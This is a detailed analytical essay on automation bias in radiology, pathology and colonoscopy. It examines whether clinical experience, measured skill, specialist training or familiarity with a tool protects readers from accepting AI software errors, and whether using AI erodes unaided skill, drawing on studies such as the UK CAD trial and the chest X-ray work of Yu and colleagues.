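The model predicts that someone with over 15 years of experience would score 0.18 lower than someone with under five. But only two participants were in the lowest band and 15 were in the highest, so the main comparison is between those 15 and the eight participants with 5 to 10 years. The model predicts a difference of 0.12 between these two groups.

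Experienced pathologists may be more consistent in their estimates, which could explain part of that difference. The formula uses distances and ignores direction, so a participant who moves away from the AI's estimate can still appear to rely on it. If someone estimates 30% unaided, sees an AI estimate of 50% and then says 20%, the score is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. People whose estimates vary from one day to the next would therefore get higher scores even if they ignored the AI.

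Participants who were confident before seeing the AI's estimate relied on it somewhat less, but those who were confident while using it had relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that reassurance from the AI leads people to follow it. People could also feel more confident because the AI agrees with the answer they have settled on. Either way, a reviewer's confidence in a decision made with the machine is not good evidence of independent judgement.

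Time pressure increased average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, but participants overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without it. These errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19. The study did not test whether experienced pathologists coped better with the time limit.

Relying less on the AI is useful only if people do so mainly when it is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their more experienced participants may have underused good advice. There is a hint of this in mammography too. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to both breasts on 15 mammograms. The radiologists could click to see AI suggestions, which the researchers had again prepared. About a quarter of the ratings that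 were too low came from radiologists who looked at a correct suggestion and then chose a lower category. Radiologists who read at least five mammograms a week made 95% of these errors, but we would need to know their share of all ratings to tell whether they were unusually prone to them.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in average error between radiologists who read many mammograms and those who read few, or between those who had read one recently and those who had not. In this average, ratings that were too high appear to cancel out ratings that were too low. The reported averages are only 0.05 to 0.06 of a category, even though 36% of the ratings were wrong. Four of the suggestions were too high and four were too low by the same total amount, so a radiologist who followed all eight could have had an average error of zero. Such a measure would be almost useless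 for detecting differences in acceptance, so the finding seems to be weak evidence against the Cologne result, even with 92 radiologists.

Resistance to machine errors may also not rise or fall steadily with experience. In the same study, the radiologists who read the fewest mammograms and those who read the most were more likely than the rest to give a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research in which both novices and experts tended to reject algorithmic advice, novices because they could not judge it and experts because they felt accountable for their own decisions. Comparing only the averages for junior and senior readers would miss such a pattern. Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group of radiologists and also found that years of experience did not reliably predict how AI affected their performance.

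### False alarms and missed findings

These results suggest that seniority may protect readers more against false alarms than against missed findings. A plausible reason is that a false alarm directs the reader to a particular spot, and someone who has seen hundreds of harmless vessel loops can recognise another one. When the software misses something, there is no mark to examine, so the reader's knowledge helps only if they look at the right place and take the finding seriously. A missing prompt can discourage both.

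Experience with the software could add to this difference. Readers see many false prompts and learn to dismiss them, but they rarely discover that the software has missed something. Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. They thought it was the human's job to sort out the false alarms. The very experienced readers, however, reported searching more carefully for further aneurysms once they had found one, which could help them catch what the software missed.

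The Cologne experiment offers some evidence that experience protects readers, because inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high more than the others did. Dratsch and colleagues calculated a "degree of bias" towards the wrong suggestions. For suggestions that were too high, it averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers, and the inexperienced group differed significantly from each of the others. These scores cannot be average shifts per mammogram, because a shift of four categories would span the whole scale from 1 to 5. A suggestion that is too high resembles a false alarm, though it may concern a real cancer if the software suggests a 5 instead of a 4.

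The main evidence on missed findings is the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, whose readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The table compares their results with those of Kim and colleagues, showing the change in error rate when readers used the software.

| | False alarms | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Junior readers | +40 points (residents, aneurysms) | Not measured in either study |
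| Senior readers | −7 points (neuroradiologists, aneurysms); −18 points (screening readers, mammograms) | +32 points (screening readers, mammograms) |

The senior readers resisted false alarms, but their performance fell sharply when the software missed a cancer. Long experience therefore does not make readers immune to the software's misses, though it may still offer some protection, since nobody measured how much junior readers' performance would have fallen on the same cancers. The two studies also differ in the organ, the type of image and the software, and many of the false prompts in the mammography study had low scores, which may have made them unusually easy to dismiss.

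If junior readers lost fewer percentage points on cancers the software missed, the reason might be that they find fewer of these cancers unaided. Suppose they would find 30% unaided, compared with 71% for senior readers. If they found none when using the software, their detection rate would fall by only 30 points. The seniors' rate fell by 32 points, to 39%, so the seniors would have the higher excess error rate despite finding far more of the cancers. A fair test would also have to report the switch rate and the final detection rate.

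However, seniority may also offer some protection against misses, though perhaps less than against false alarms. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, which examines cancers that pathologists missed because of AI assistance, concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable to over-reliance.

The experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues included both types of error and readers with different amounts of practice, so it comes closest to a direct test. Radiologists gave ratings that were too low in 73% of cases where the suggestion was too low, and too high in 58% of cases where it was too high. Neither kind of shared error showed a clear pattern by reading volume or by how recently the radiologist had read a mammogram. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers described the patterns without estimating acceptance at each level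 of experience, and they measured weekly volume rather than years of practice. The radiologists also did not read the same cases unaided, and most of the wrong suggestions were off by only one category.

A proper test would have junior and senior readers assess the same false alarms and missed findings, with and without the software, and compare how much seniority reduced the excess error rate for each type. This would require far more than three or five senior readers. In Cologne, accuracy with wrong suggestions varied between readers of the same level with a standard deviation of 9 to 14 points. If the standard deviation is 13 points for each of the four accuracies involved (false alarms and missed findings, each with and without software), and the four vary independently, the standard deviation of the combined measure is 13 × √4 = 26 points. The study would then need about 27 readers in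 each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between junior and senior readers.

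## Whether measured skill protects readers

Years of practice are only a rough guide to a reader's accuracy. Measured skill is how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases when reading unaided. Researchers can calculate it for anyone who has read enough cases with known outcomes. A reanalysis of the UK trial of the ImageChecker found that the software slightly helped most readers and harmed the best ones. That result is probably at least partly a statistical artefact. A larger study of current AI found that skill did not predict who benefited. Neither study establishes whether skilled readers accept fewer machine errors.

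### The UK trial and its reanalysis

Taylor and colleagues found that the prompts had no significant average effect on the 50 readers in the UK trial. With or without CAD, the readers missed about a quarter of the cancers and recalled about 18% of the healthy women. Even on the second set of cases, which favoured the software, sensitivity rose only from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance. They also found no evidence that the prompts affected able and less able readers differently.

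Readers can change individual decisions without changing the average. Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's two decisions about each cancer and found that 422 of 2,988 pairs (14%) differed.

| CAD output for the cancer | Missed without CAD, recalled with it | Recalled without CAD, missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 147 | 113 |
| Not marked correctly | 73 | 89 |

Readers' decisions improved more often than they got worse when the software was right, and the reverse was true when it was wrong, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But in 113 cases, readers gave up a correct decision about a cancer that the software had marked. Many of the changes must therefore be due to ordinary inconsistency, or some other effect of the prompts, rather than acceptance of a machine error.

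Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, suspected that CAD helped some readers on some cancers and harmed others, and that these effects cancelled out. They measured each reader's skill with Youden's index:

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls every woman with cancer and no healthy women scores 1, and one who recalls both groups at the same rate scores 0. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% scores 0.65. A reader with 90% and 75% gets the same score, being more willing to recall but no better at telling cancers from healthy cases. Without CAD, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

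The difficulty of a cancer was the share of readers who missed it without CAD. The average difficulty was 0.24, and 18 of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of 0 because every reader recalled them.

Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two formulas to the decisions about cancers, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without it. Each formula gives the probability that a reader with a certain skill recalls a cancer of a certain difficulty. The fitting procedure started with a constant and added terms for skill, difficulty and combinations of the two, keeping a term only if it improved the fit by more than a penalty for the added complexity. The estimated effect of CAD is the difference between the two formulas:

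effect of CAD = probability of recall with CAD − probability of recall without CAD

The researchers plotted this effect for every combination of skill and difficulty and used the plot to choose dividing lines. A skill of 0.65 separated the six best readers, whom CAD seemed to hinder, from the other 44. A difficulty of 0.5 separated 15 hard cancers from 45 easy ones. The researchers then used the readers' actual decisions to compare sensitivity with and without CAD in these groups.

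| Readers | Cancers | Decisions without CAD | Sensitivity without CAD | Change with CAD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled | 45 easy | 1,977 | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 44 less skilled | 15 hard | 659 | 29.3% | Not reported |
| 6 most skilled | 45 easy | 269 | 92.2% | Not reported |
| 6 most skilled | 15 hard | 89 | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

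With CAD, the 44 readers recalled about 32 more easy cancers, and the six best readers recalled about 13 fewer hard ones. The paired decisions show a net gain of 18 over all the cancers, so the two unreported changes, for the 44 readers on hard cancers and the six best on easy ones, must have roughly cancelled out.

In a later handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues offer an explanation. When the software fails to mark a hard cancer, the best readers have more correct decisions to lose, because less sensitive readers rarely recognise hard cancers anyway. Less sensitive readers have more to gain on easy cancers, because they miss more of these and the software usually marks them.

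This explanation fits the general pattern but not the numbers. The 44 readers recalled 29% of the hard cancers without CAD, not far below the 40% of the six best. As a much larger group, they made 193 correct decisions about hard cancers, compared with 36 by the best readers. If they had lost the same proportion as the best readers, they would have recalled about 70 fewer hard cancers. The loss was at most about 22, since the six best readers missed only 21 easy cancers without CAD and could not have gained more than that to offset it. Either something about skilled readers made them respond differently to CAD, or the apparent loss among the six was misleading.

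### A larger study of chest X-rays

Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with 140 radiologists, chest X-rays from 324 patients and 15 tasks, such as judging whether there was fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. Of the radiologists, 107 each read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it. The other 33 each read the same 60 cases with and without AI, with at least two weeks between sessions. Before starting, all 140 learned about the AI's performance and saw examples of its predictions.

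The AI gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each finding, and the radiologists gave their own. The correct answer was the average of the probabilities given by five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience. If this was 95 and a radiologist said 80, the error was 15 points. The main measure of benefit was

benefit of AI = error without AI − error with AI

Averaged over all the tasks, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from a benefit of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these differences were large enough to change some radiologists' rank among their colleagues. On the broadest task, judging whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effect varied much more, from a benefit of 5.6 points to a loss of 8.9.

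None of the characteristics that Yu and colleagues tested reliably predicted who would benefit. They compared radiologists with up to six years of experience to those with more, chest specialists to others, and those who had used AI tools to those who had not. They also combined all three characteristics to predict which radiologists would benefit less and which would benefit more. The group predicted to benefit less gained 0.09 points, and the other group gained 0.07.

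If the researchers had known in advance who would benefit most, they could have split the readers into one half that gained 0.47 points and another that lost 0.36. Predictions based on the readers' characteristics separated them far less well. However, the estimate for each predicted group had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the real difference between the groups could still be around 0.4 points.

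Skill was no better at predicting how much radiologists benefited from AI. Those who made larger errors without AI appeared to benefit slightly more, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Three of the 15 tasks showed a significant relationship when tested separately, but none did after correction for multiple testing. Measuring performance by AUC instead gave similar results.

Skilled radiologists kept their advantage when using AI. When Yu and colleagues grouped readings by the radiologist's skill without AI, the average error with AI was 8.0 points in the most skilled group and 14.9 in the least skilled. Unaided skill therefore predicts well who will make the best decisions with AI, though it poorly predicts how much the AI will change those decisions.

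The size of the AI's error mattered more. Radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average when the AI's error was below 20 points, but grew by 16.8 points when it was above 80. The direction of the AI's error also mattered, as the table shows. Positive numbers mean the radiologists were more accurate with AI.

| Size of the AI's error | Benefit when the AI's probability was too low | Benefit when it was too high |
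|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| 20 to 40 points | +2.7 | −2.9 |
| 40 to 60 points | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 60 to 80 points | −3.6 (not statistically significant) | −7.0 |
| Above 80 points | No cases | −16.8 |

Surprisingly, radiologists became more accurate when the AI's probability was up to 60 points too low. This may be because the two columns contain different kinds of cases. The AI can badly underestimate a finding only if it is probably present, and badly overestimate one only if it is probably absent. Most findings were absent from most X-rays, so radiologists working alone would often have given a probability close to 0, and a very high number from the AI could raise their estimates a lot. Yu and colleagues warn that the results do not show how the AI influenced radiologists' thinking, because its errors were not assigned at random.

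The pattern is also the opposite of what Taib and colleagues found in mammography, where experienced readers resisted false alarms but missed many of the cancers the software missed. The display may partly explain this. A mammography tool can leave a cancer unmarked, whereas this AI gave a number for every finding, so the radiologist always had a reason to consider it.

### Regression to the mean and split sampling

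Yu and colleagues would have reached the wrong conclusion about skill if they had relied on the same cases to measure both skill and benefit from AI. In that analysis, each extra point of error without AI went with about 0.3 points more benefit (p < 0.001), so weaker radiologists seemed to gain from AI and stronger ones to lose. This pattern was caused by regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme score to score closer to average when measured again.

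Suppose 100 readers are equally skilled, and each has a 50% chance of recalling any of ten hard cancers. On average they recall five, but about five or six readers will recall eight or more by luck, averaging 8.2. Now all 100 read the same cases again with software that has no effect on them. Because the lucky readers are no more skilled than the rest, their average falls to 5, and the software seems to have made them miss 3.2 more cancers each. It also seems to have helped the readers who first recalled two or fewer, whose average rises to 5.

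Split sampling avoids this by measuring skill on one set of cases and the software's effect on another. In the example, suppose everyone also reads ten other equally hard cancers with and without the software.

| Average score of the readers picked as best | Cancers used to pick them | Other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 8.2 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |
| With software | 5 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |
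| Apparent effect of software | −3.2 | 0 |

Luck on the first ten cancers does not carry over to the others, so the apparent harm disappears. If some readers really were more skilled, they would keep part of their advantage on the other cancers, and a real effect of the software would still appear.

For each case that a radiologist had read without AI, Yu and colleagues measured skill from all the radiologist's other unaided cases, so luck on that case could not affect both sides of the comparison. A smaller problem remained, because noise in the measure of skill makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. They estimated the noise and scaled up the result to compensate.

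The size of the illusion depends on how much of the variation between readers is luck. If skill has no real connection with benefit, then the false relationship is

apparent extra benefit per point of error = variance due to chance / total variance between readers

This formula would give the 0.3 in the chest X-ray study if about 30% of the variance in the radiologists' unaided errors came from chance. Luck can therefore create a strong and highly significant pattern even with dozens of cases per reader.

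### Applying the test to the UK trial

Povyakalo and colleagues used the same readings without CAD both to pick the six best readers and as the baseline for measuring CAD's effect on them. Any luck that helped these readers into the top group also raised their baseline, so we would expect them to perform worse with CAD even if it had no effect.

The results look a lot like this. The sensitivity of the six best readers on hard cancers fell from 40.4% to about 26%, close to the 29.3% that the other readers achieved without CAD. Luck would also be most visible on hard cancers, because almost everyone scored around 90% on the easy ones, which left little room for a lucky reader to stand out.

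We can roughly estimate how much luck there was, because nearly every reader made two decisions about every case. They changed 14.1% of their decisions about the 60 cancers and 18.1% of those about the 120 healthy women. Suppose that all of these changes were ordinary inconsistency. Half of each rate then gives the average chance variance of a single decision, and dividing by the number of cases gives the variance of the reader's score:

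variance due to chance = 0.141 / (2 × 60) + 0.181 / (2 × 120) = 0.0019

The total variance of the 50 skill scores was about 0.0053, so chance would account for about 36% of it. The six best readers averaged about 0.70, which is 0.13 above the mean. On a second reading without CAD, their average should therefore fall by about 0.36 × 0.13, or 0.05.

About 0.03 of this would be a loss of sensitivity, or ten cancers among the six readers. Roughly half of those would be hard cancers, where decisions are least consistent. Those five, out of 89 decisions, would account for about 6 of the 14.5 points. The remaining loss of about 9 points could easily be chance too, because the original result had a margin of error of 11 points in either direction.

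This estimate could be too high or too low. If CAD caused many of the changed decisions, the readers were more consistent than assumed, and luck explains less. Picking the hardest cancers from the same readings also slightly weakens the illusion, since readers had missed some of them through bad luck. But each difficulty score averages about 50 decisions, so luck has little effect on it. However, the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effect of CAD seemed to change direction. This tends to exaggerate differences between groups, and neither the estimate nor the published confidence interval accounts for it.

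Povyakalo and colleagues argue that regression to the mean had no significant influence because the readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity without CAD (p = 0.08). This is unconvincing because, with only 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is hardly evidence of no relationship. Sensitivity is part of the skill score, so the two must be related, and a reader who recalls a few extra cancers by luck automatically scores higher. The overall correlation is weak partly because readers who recall more women tend to gain sensitivity but lose specificity, so we can infer little from it about whether the top six were lucky.

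The argument also somewhat weakens the result. Povyakalo and colleagues point out that, without CAD, the best readers were not significantly more sensitive than the others on hard cancers, so the figure of 40.4% may be too high. All 50 readers together recalled 30.6% of the hard cancers, and a fall from 30.6% to 26% would be less than five percentage points.

There is a second problem with using the result as evidence that skilled readers accept more machine errors. When the researchers fitted their formulas separately to different kinds of cancer, the largest loss was on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, where the software had made no miss for readers to accept. For a reader with a skill of 0.76, the estimated chance of recalling a fairly difficult cancer of this kind fell from 71% to 28%. The largest loss on cancers that CAD had not marked correctly was much smaller, from 47% to 31%.

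The 28% estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 15% to 46%, and it applies to the extreme top of the skill range, where there was about one reader. When Povyakalo and colleagues compared the actual decisions of the six best readers, they found no significant effect on either the correctly marked cancers or the other cancers, analysed separately. They did find a loss of 12 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 22) on cancers that screening had originally missed, but these included both correctly marked cancers and others.

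The best evidence in their favour comes from the earlier analysis of individual features on the paper reports. Alberdi and colleagues had calculated skill and difficulty from the readings with and without CAD together, to avoid regression to the mean. This should largely work, because a reader who was lucky without CAD is then no more likely to enter the top group than one who was lucky with it. The top 10% to 20% of readers still did significantly worse with CAD on features of medium difficulty. CAD reduced misses by up to 10% among the less skilled readers, who made up most of the sample.

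This makes it harder to dismiss the harm to skilled readers as chance. However, it is a second analysis of the same trial, not a replication, and 10% to 20% of the sample is only five to ten people. The features were again cancers that CAD had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract good readers, or that readers who see many false prompts may start to treat a prompt as a reason to be less suspicious of a doubtful feature. Either would be a real harm, but a different one from accepting a machine error.

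A split-sample analysis of the trial would be a useful check. The 180 cases came in three sets of 60, so researchers could rank the readers on two sets, measure the effect of CAD on the third, and repeat this with each set in turn. The top group would still be small, but the luck that helped its members rank highly would no longer raise their baseline scores.

### Average benefit and acceptance of errors

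The chest X-ray study properly accounts for luck, but it does not rule out that skill protects readers from machine errors. Yu and colleagues tested whether skill predicts the average benefit of AI across all cases, and the AI was nearly right in most of them. In that average, as in the screening trials, gains from good predictions can hide losses from bad ones.

The averages barely reflect the AI's worst errors. The AI was wrong by more than 80 points in only 371 of the readings analysed, and by less than 20 in 176,130. If a radiologist lost twice as much as average on these very large errors, their overall benefit would fall by less than 0.04 points, while benefits across radiologists ranged over nearly three points. Smaller errors were more common and would affect the averages more, but the averages could still fail to show a real difference in acceptance between skilled and unskilled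 radiologists.

Some evidence suggests that skill helps readers resist CAD's errors. When Alberdi presented the analysis of individual features at a conference in 2008, AuntMinnieEurope reported that readers who were better at telling cancers from healthy cases without CAD were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks. This would fit with the smaller effect of false alarms on senior readers in other experiments. But people who read consistently tend both to score well and to change their answers less often, whatever the software shows. A second unaided reading would help to separate the effect of skill from that of consistency.

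An experiment outside medicine suggests the opposite. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study of spelling and grammar software by Galletta and colleagues, in which 33 students proofread a one-page business letter. For about half of them, Microsoft Word underlined possible errors. The researchers had expected the software to mislead the weaker students. The San Mateo Daily Journal gives the average number of errors for students grouped by verbal score on the SAT, a US university admissions test.

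| Students | Errors without software | Errors with software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher verbal scores | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Lower verbal scores | 12.3 | 17 | +4.7 |

The better students lost most of their advantage when they used the software. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because their skill scores came from a separate, earlier test. They also made more correct decisions without the software, so they had more that could become wrong when they used it.

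The 33 students were split into four groups, so each average comes from only about eight people, and different students worked with and without the software. The students were not expert proofreaders, and proofreading a letter with underlined words is very different from reading a mammogram. Still, the experiment measured skill independently and then measured performance with imperfect software, which none of the radiology studies has done for machine errors alone. If radiologists behaved the same way, the most skilled would show the largest excess error rate on the software's mistakes, even if they still made slightly fewer errors than everyone else.

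## Specialist training and familiarity with the tool

Experience can also mean specialist training, or time spent with a particular tool. Yu and colleagues found that neither predicted how much a radiologist's accuracy would benefit from AI, but the average benefit can hide differences in how radiologists respond to its errors. Specialists tend to be more accurate than generalists whether the advice they get is right or wrong, so their higher accuracy after wrong advice does not show that they are harder to mislead. Readers seem to agree with a tool more often over time, but it is unclear whether they have learned when to trust it or have stopped checking.

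### General radiologists and breast specialists

General radiologists read about 70% of screening mammograms in the United States. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 of them with 35 radiologists who had extra training in breast or women's imaging, before and after their practices adopted AI. The study covers 577,742 mammograms, and its full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. It helps to separate the effect of specialist training from that of experience, because the generalists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists only 11 (Hall, 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*).

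| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | General radiologists | Breast specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI (with older CAD) | 3.76 | 4.47 |
| With AI | 4.99 | 4.76 |
| Statistically significant change? | Yes | No |

The generalists found fewer cancers than the specialists without AI, despite having more years of experience. With AI, they found about as many, and their recall rate rose from 9.1% to 10.4%. That is about 13 more recalls and 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one more cancer for every 11 extra recalls, which is a good yield for screening.

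These figures measure overall performance, not how readers responded when the software was wrong. The researchers had no data on cancers found after a negative screen, so the results exclude any cancer that both the software and the reader missed.

The change also involved more than marks on the screen. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), an announcement from the vendor DeepHealth, describes a second step in which an expert reviewed mammograms that the software flagged as suspicious but the radiologist cleared. Some of the generalists' gain may therefore come from specialists. The expert can catch a cancer that the first reader dismissed only if the software flagged it.

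### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) measured the response to wrong advice in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with diagnostic advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

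The first two rows below follow from the published results, and the last two are the published figures.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Doctors who got both wrong-advice cases right | 28% | 17% |
| Doctors who got both wrong-advice cases wrong | 28% | 42% |

The radiologists were about 15 percentage points more accurate than the other doctors when the advice was right and about 13 points more accurate when it was wrong. Their training seems to have made them better at reading X-rays in general, but not especially resistant to bad advice. As in the Cologne experiment, nobody read the cases without advice, so we can't tell how many of either group's errors came from accepting the advice.

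Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice. None of the characteristics they measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which doctors were susceptible. This may be because two cases are far too few to identify people who are unusually easy to mislead, even if such people exist. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of a correct diagnosis after wrong advice, 25% would get both cases wrong by luck, and the actual figure was 28%. For the other doctors, luck alone would give 39%, and the actual figure was 42%.

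The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they were no less likely to be misled by it. A specialist's stated scepticism is therefore a weak safeguard. The result also suggests that some apparent automation bias is deference to advice in general. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) summarises a later experiment with 132 radiologists and 88 other doctors, in which the researchers likewise concluded that both groups may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray.

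The neuroradiologists who resisted false alarms in the aneurysm experiment are better evidence that specialist training protects readers, but there were only three of them and they were also the most senior. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, provides weak support for the same conclusion. None of 23 neuroradiologists reported checking scans less thoroughly after a negative AI result, compared with four of 42 other radiologists. The difference was not statistically significant, and people may not notice that they are checking less.

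### Learning where a tool fails or ceasing to check

Regular users might learn where a tool tends to fail and check those cases more carefully. A radiologist in the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said, "As we use it more, we learn where it often gets things wrong". But after a long run of correct outputs, users could also conclude that checking is a waste of time. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* warns that people may come to believe AI's answers too much over time. The same reader could become more careful about some kinds of error and less careful about others.

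*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a hospital system for five years after it began using AI to find pulmonary embolisms, blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of cases where the software found none.

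Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the fall in rejections could reflect either learning or automation bias. Distinguishing between them requires knowing whether the results that radiologists stopped rejecting were correct. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days of a rejected positive result, 31% had a clot on the second scan according to both the radiologist and the software. Some of the rejections may therefore have been mistakes, in which case accepting more results would be an improvement. But this evidence is limited, because the percentages imply only about 26 such patients and a clot can form between two scans.

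It is unclear whether individual radiologists changed their behaviour. The average radiologist was active in the data for only 1.7 years, so different people must have made many of the later decisions. The 187 radiologists who worked during the AI period signed reports on about 6,700 scans with a positive result, an average of 36 each, which gave them little to learn from.

Heavy users of the tool accepted its positive results about as often as light users did. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by the number of scans they had read, from a median of seven in the lowest group to 982 in the highest. Every group agreed with between 83% and 85% of positive results. Years since medical school made no clear difference either. This is some evidence against the idea that individual radiologists became more accepting through learning or habituation, but changes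 in staff or in the hospital's expectations remain possible explanations.

A smaller experiment did follow the same people. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI-written draft reports. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, while the share of drafts they considered acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have learned to use the drafts efficiently or lowered their standards.

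*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* sets out a way to estimate how readers' agreement with AI changes from one session to the next. This would deal with staff turnover, but researchers would still have to track correct and wrong outputs separately to distinguish learning from reduced checking. Readers who accepted more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones would be learning, while readers who accepted more of both would probably be checking less.

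### Noticing that a tool has got worse

A reader who has learned how a tool usually behaves can still be misled if the tool changes. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that software can become less accurate after installation without any obvious sign of malfunction. None of the studies above tested whether regular users would notice, but in the 2004 experiment with older CAD, several readers failed to notice that the software was missing far more cancers than before.

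They had little chance to notice within 60 cases, but a year of ordinary screening might not be enough either. An English reader may see only about 45 women with cancer a year. If the software misses 10% of the cancers and the reader catches half of those, the reader will discover about two misses a year. If the miss rate doubled, the reader would discover four or five. But even with no decline, the reader would still discover four or more by chance in about one year out of five.

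Pesapane recommends that radiologists write down every disagreement with the software, so that after a year they have a record of where it fails in their own department. This record would be more reliable than memory, but it would leave out cancers that both the reader and the software missed.

### Loss of unaided skill

Working with AI could also make people worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

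In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The endoscopists then used AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

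This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking, and they did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients.

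Another reason for doubt is that endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. In trials, this kind of software raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was low both with and without AI after its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the endoscopists in them worse at working without it.

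The 734 examinations with AI average about 39 per endoscopist, although each would have done others that the study left out. That seems too few to weaken a skill built up over decades. If AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely to have reduced attention on days without it than ability. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the endoscopists may have become less motivated and focused.

The journal published several replies. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who hand part of a task to a reliable tool may put their effort into other parts, and that this is harmful only if hospitals do not preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it.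 In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the software's cues may never learn to search systematically. In response, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no sign of it. The trial followed the same 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it does not need a laboratory test.

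| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

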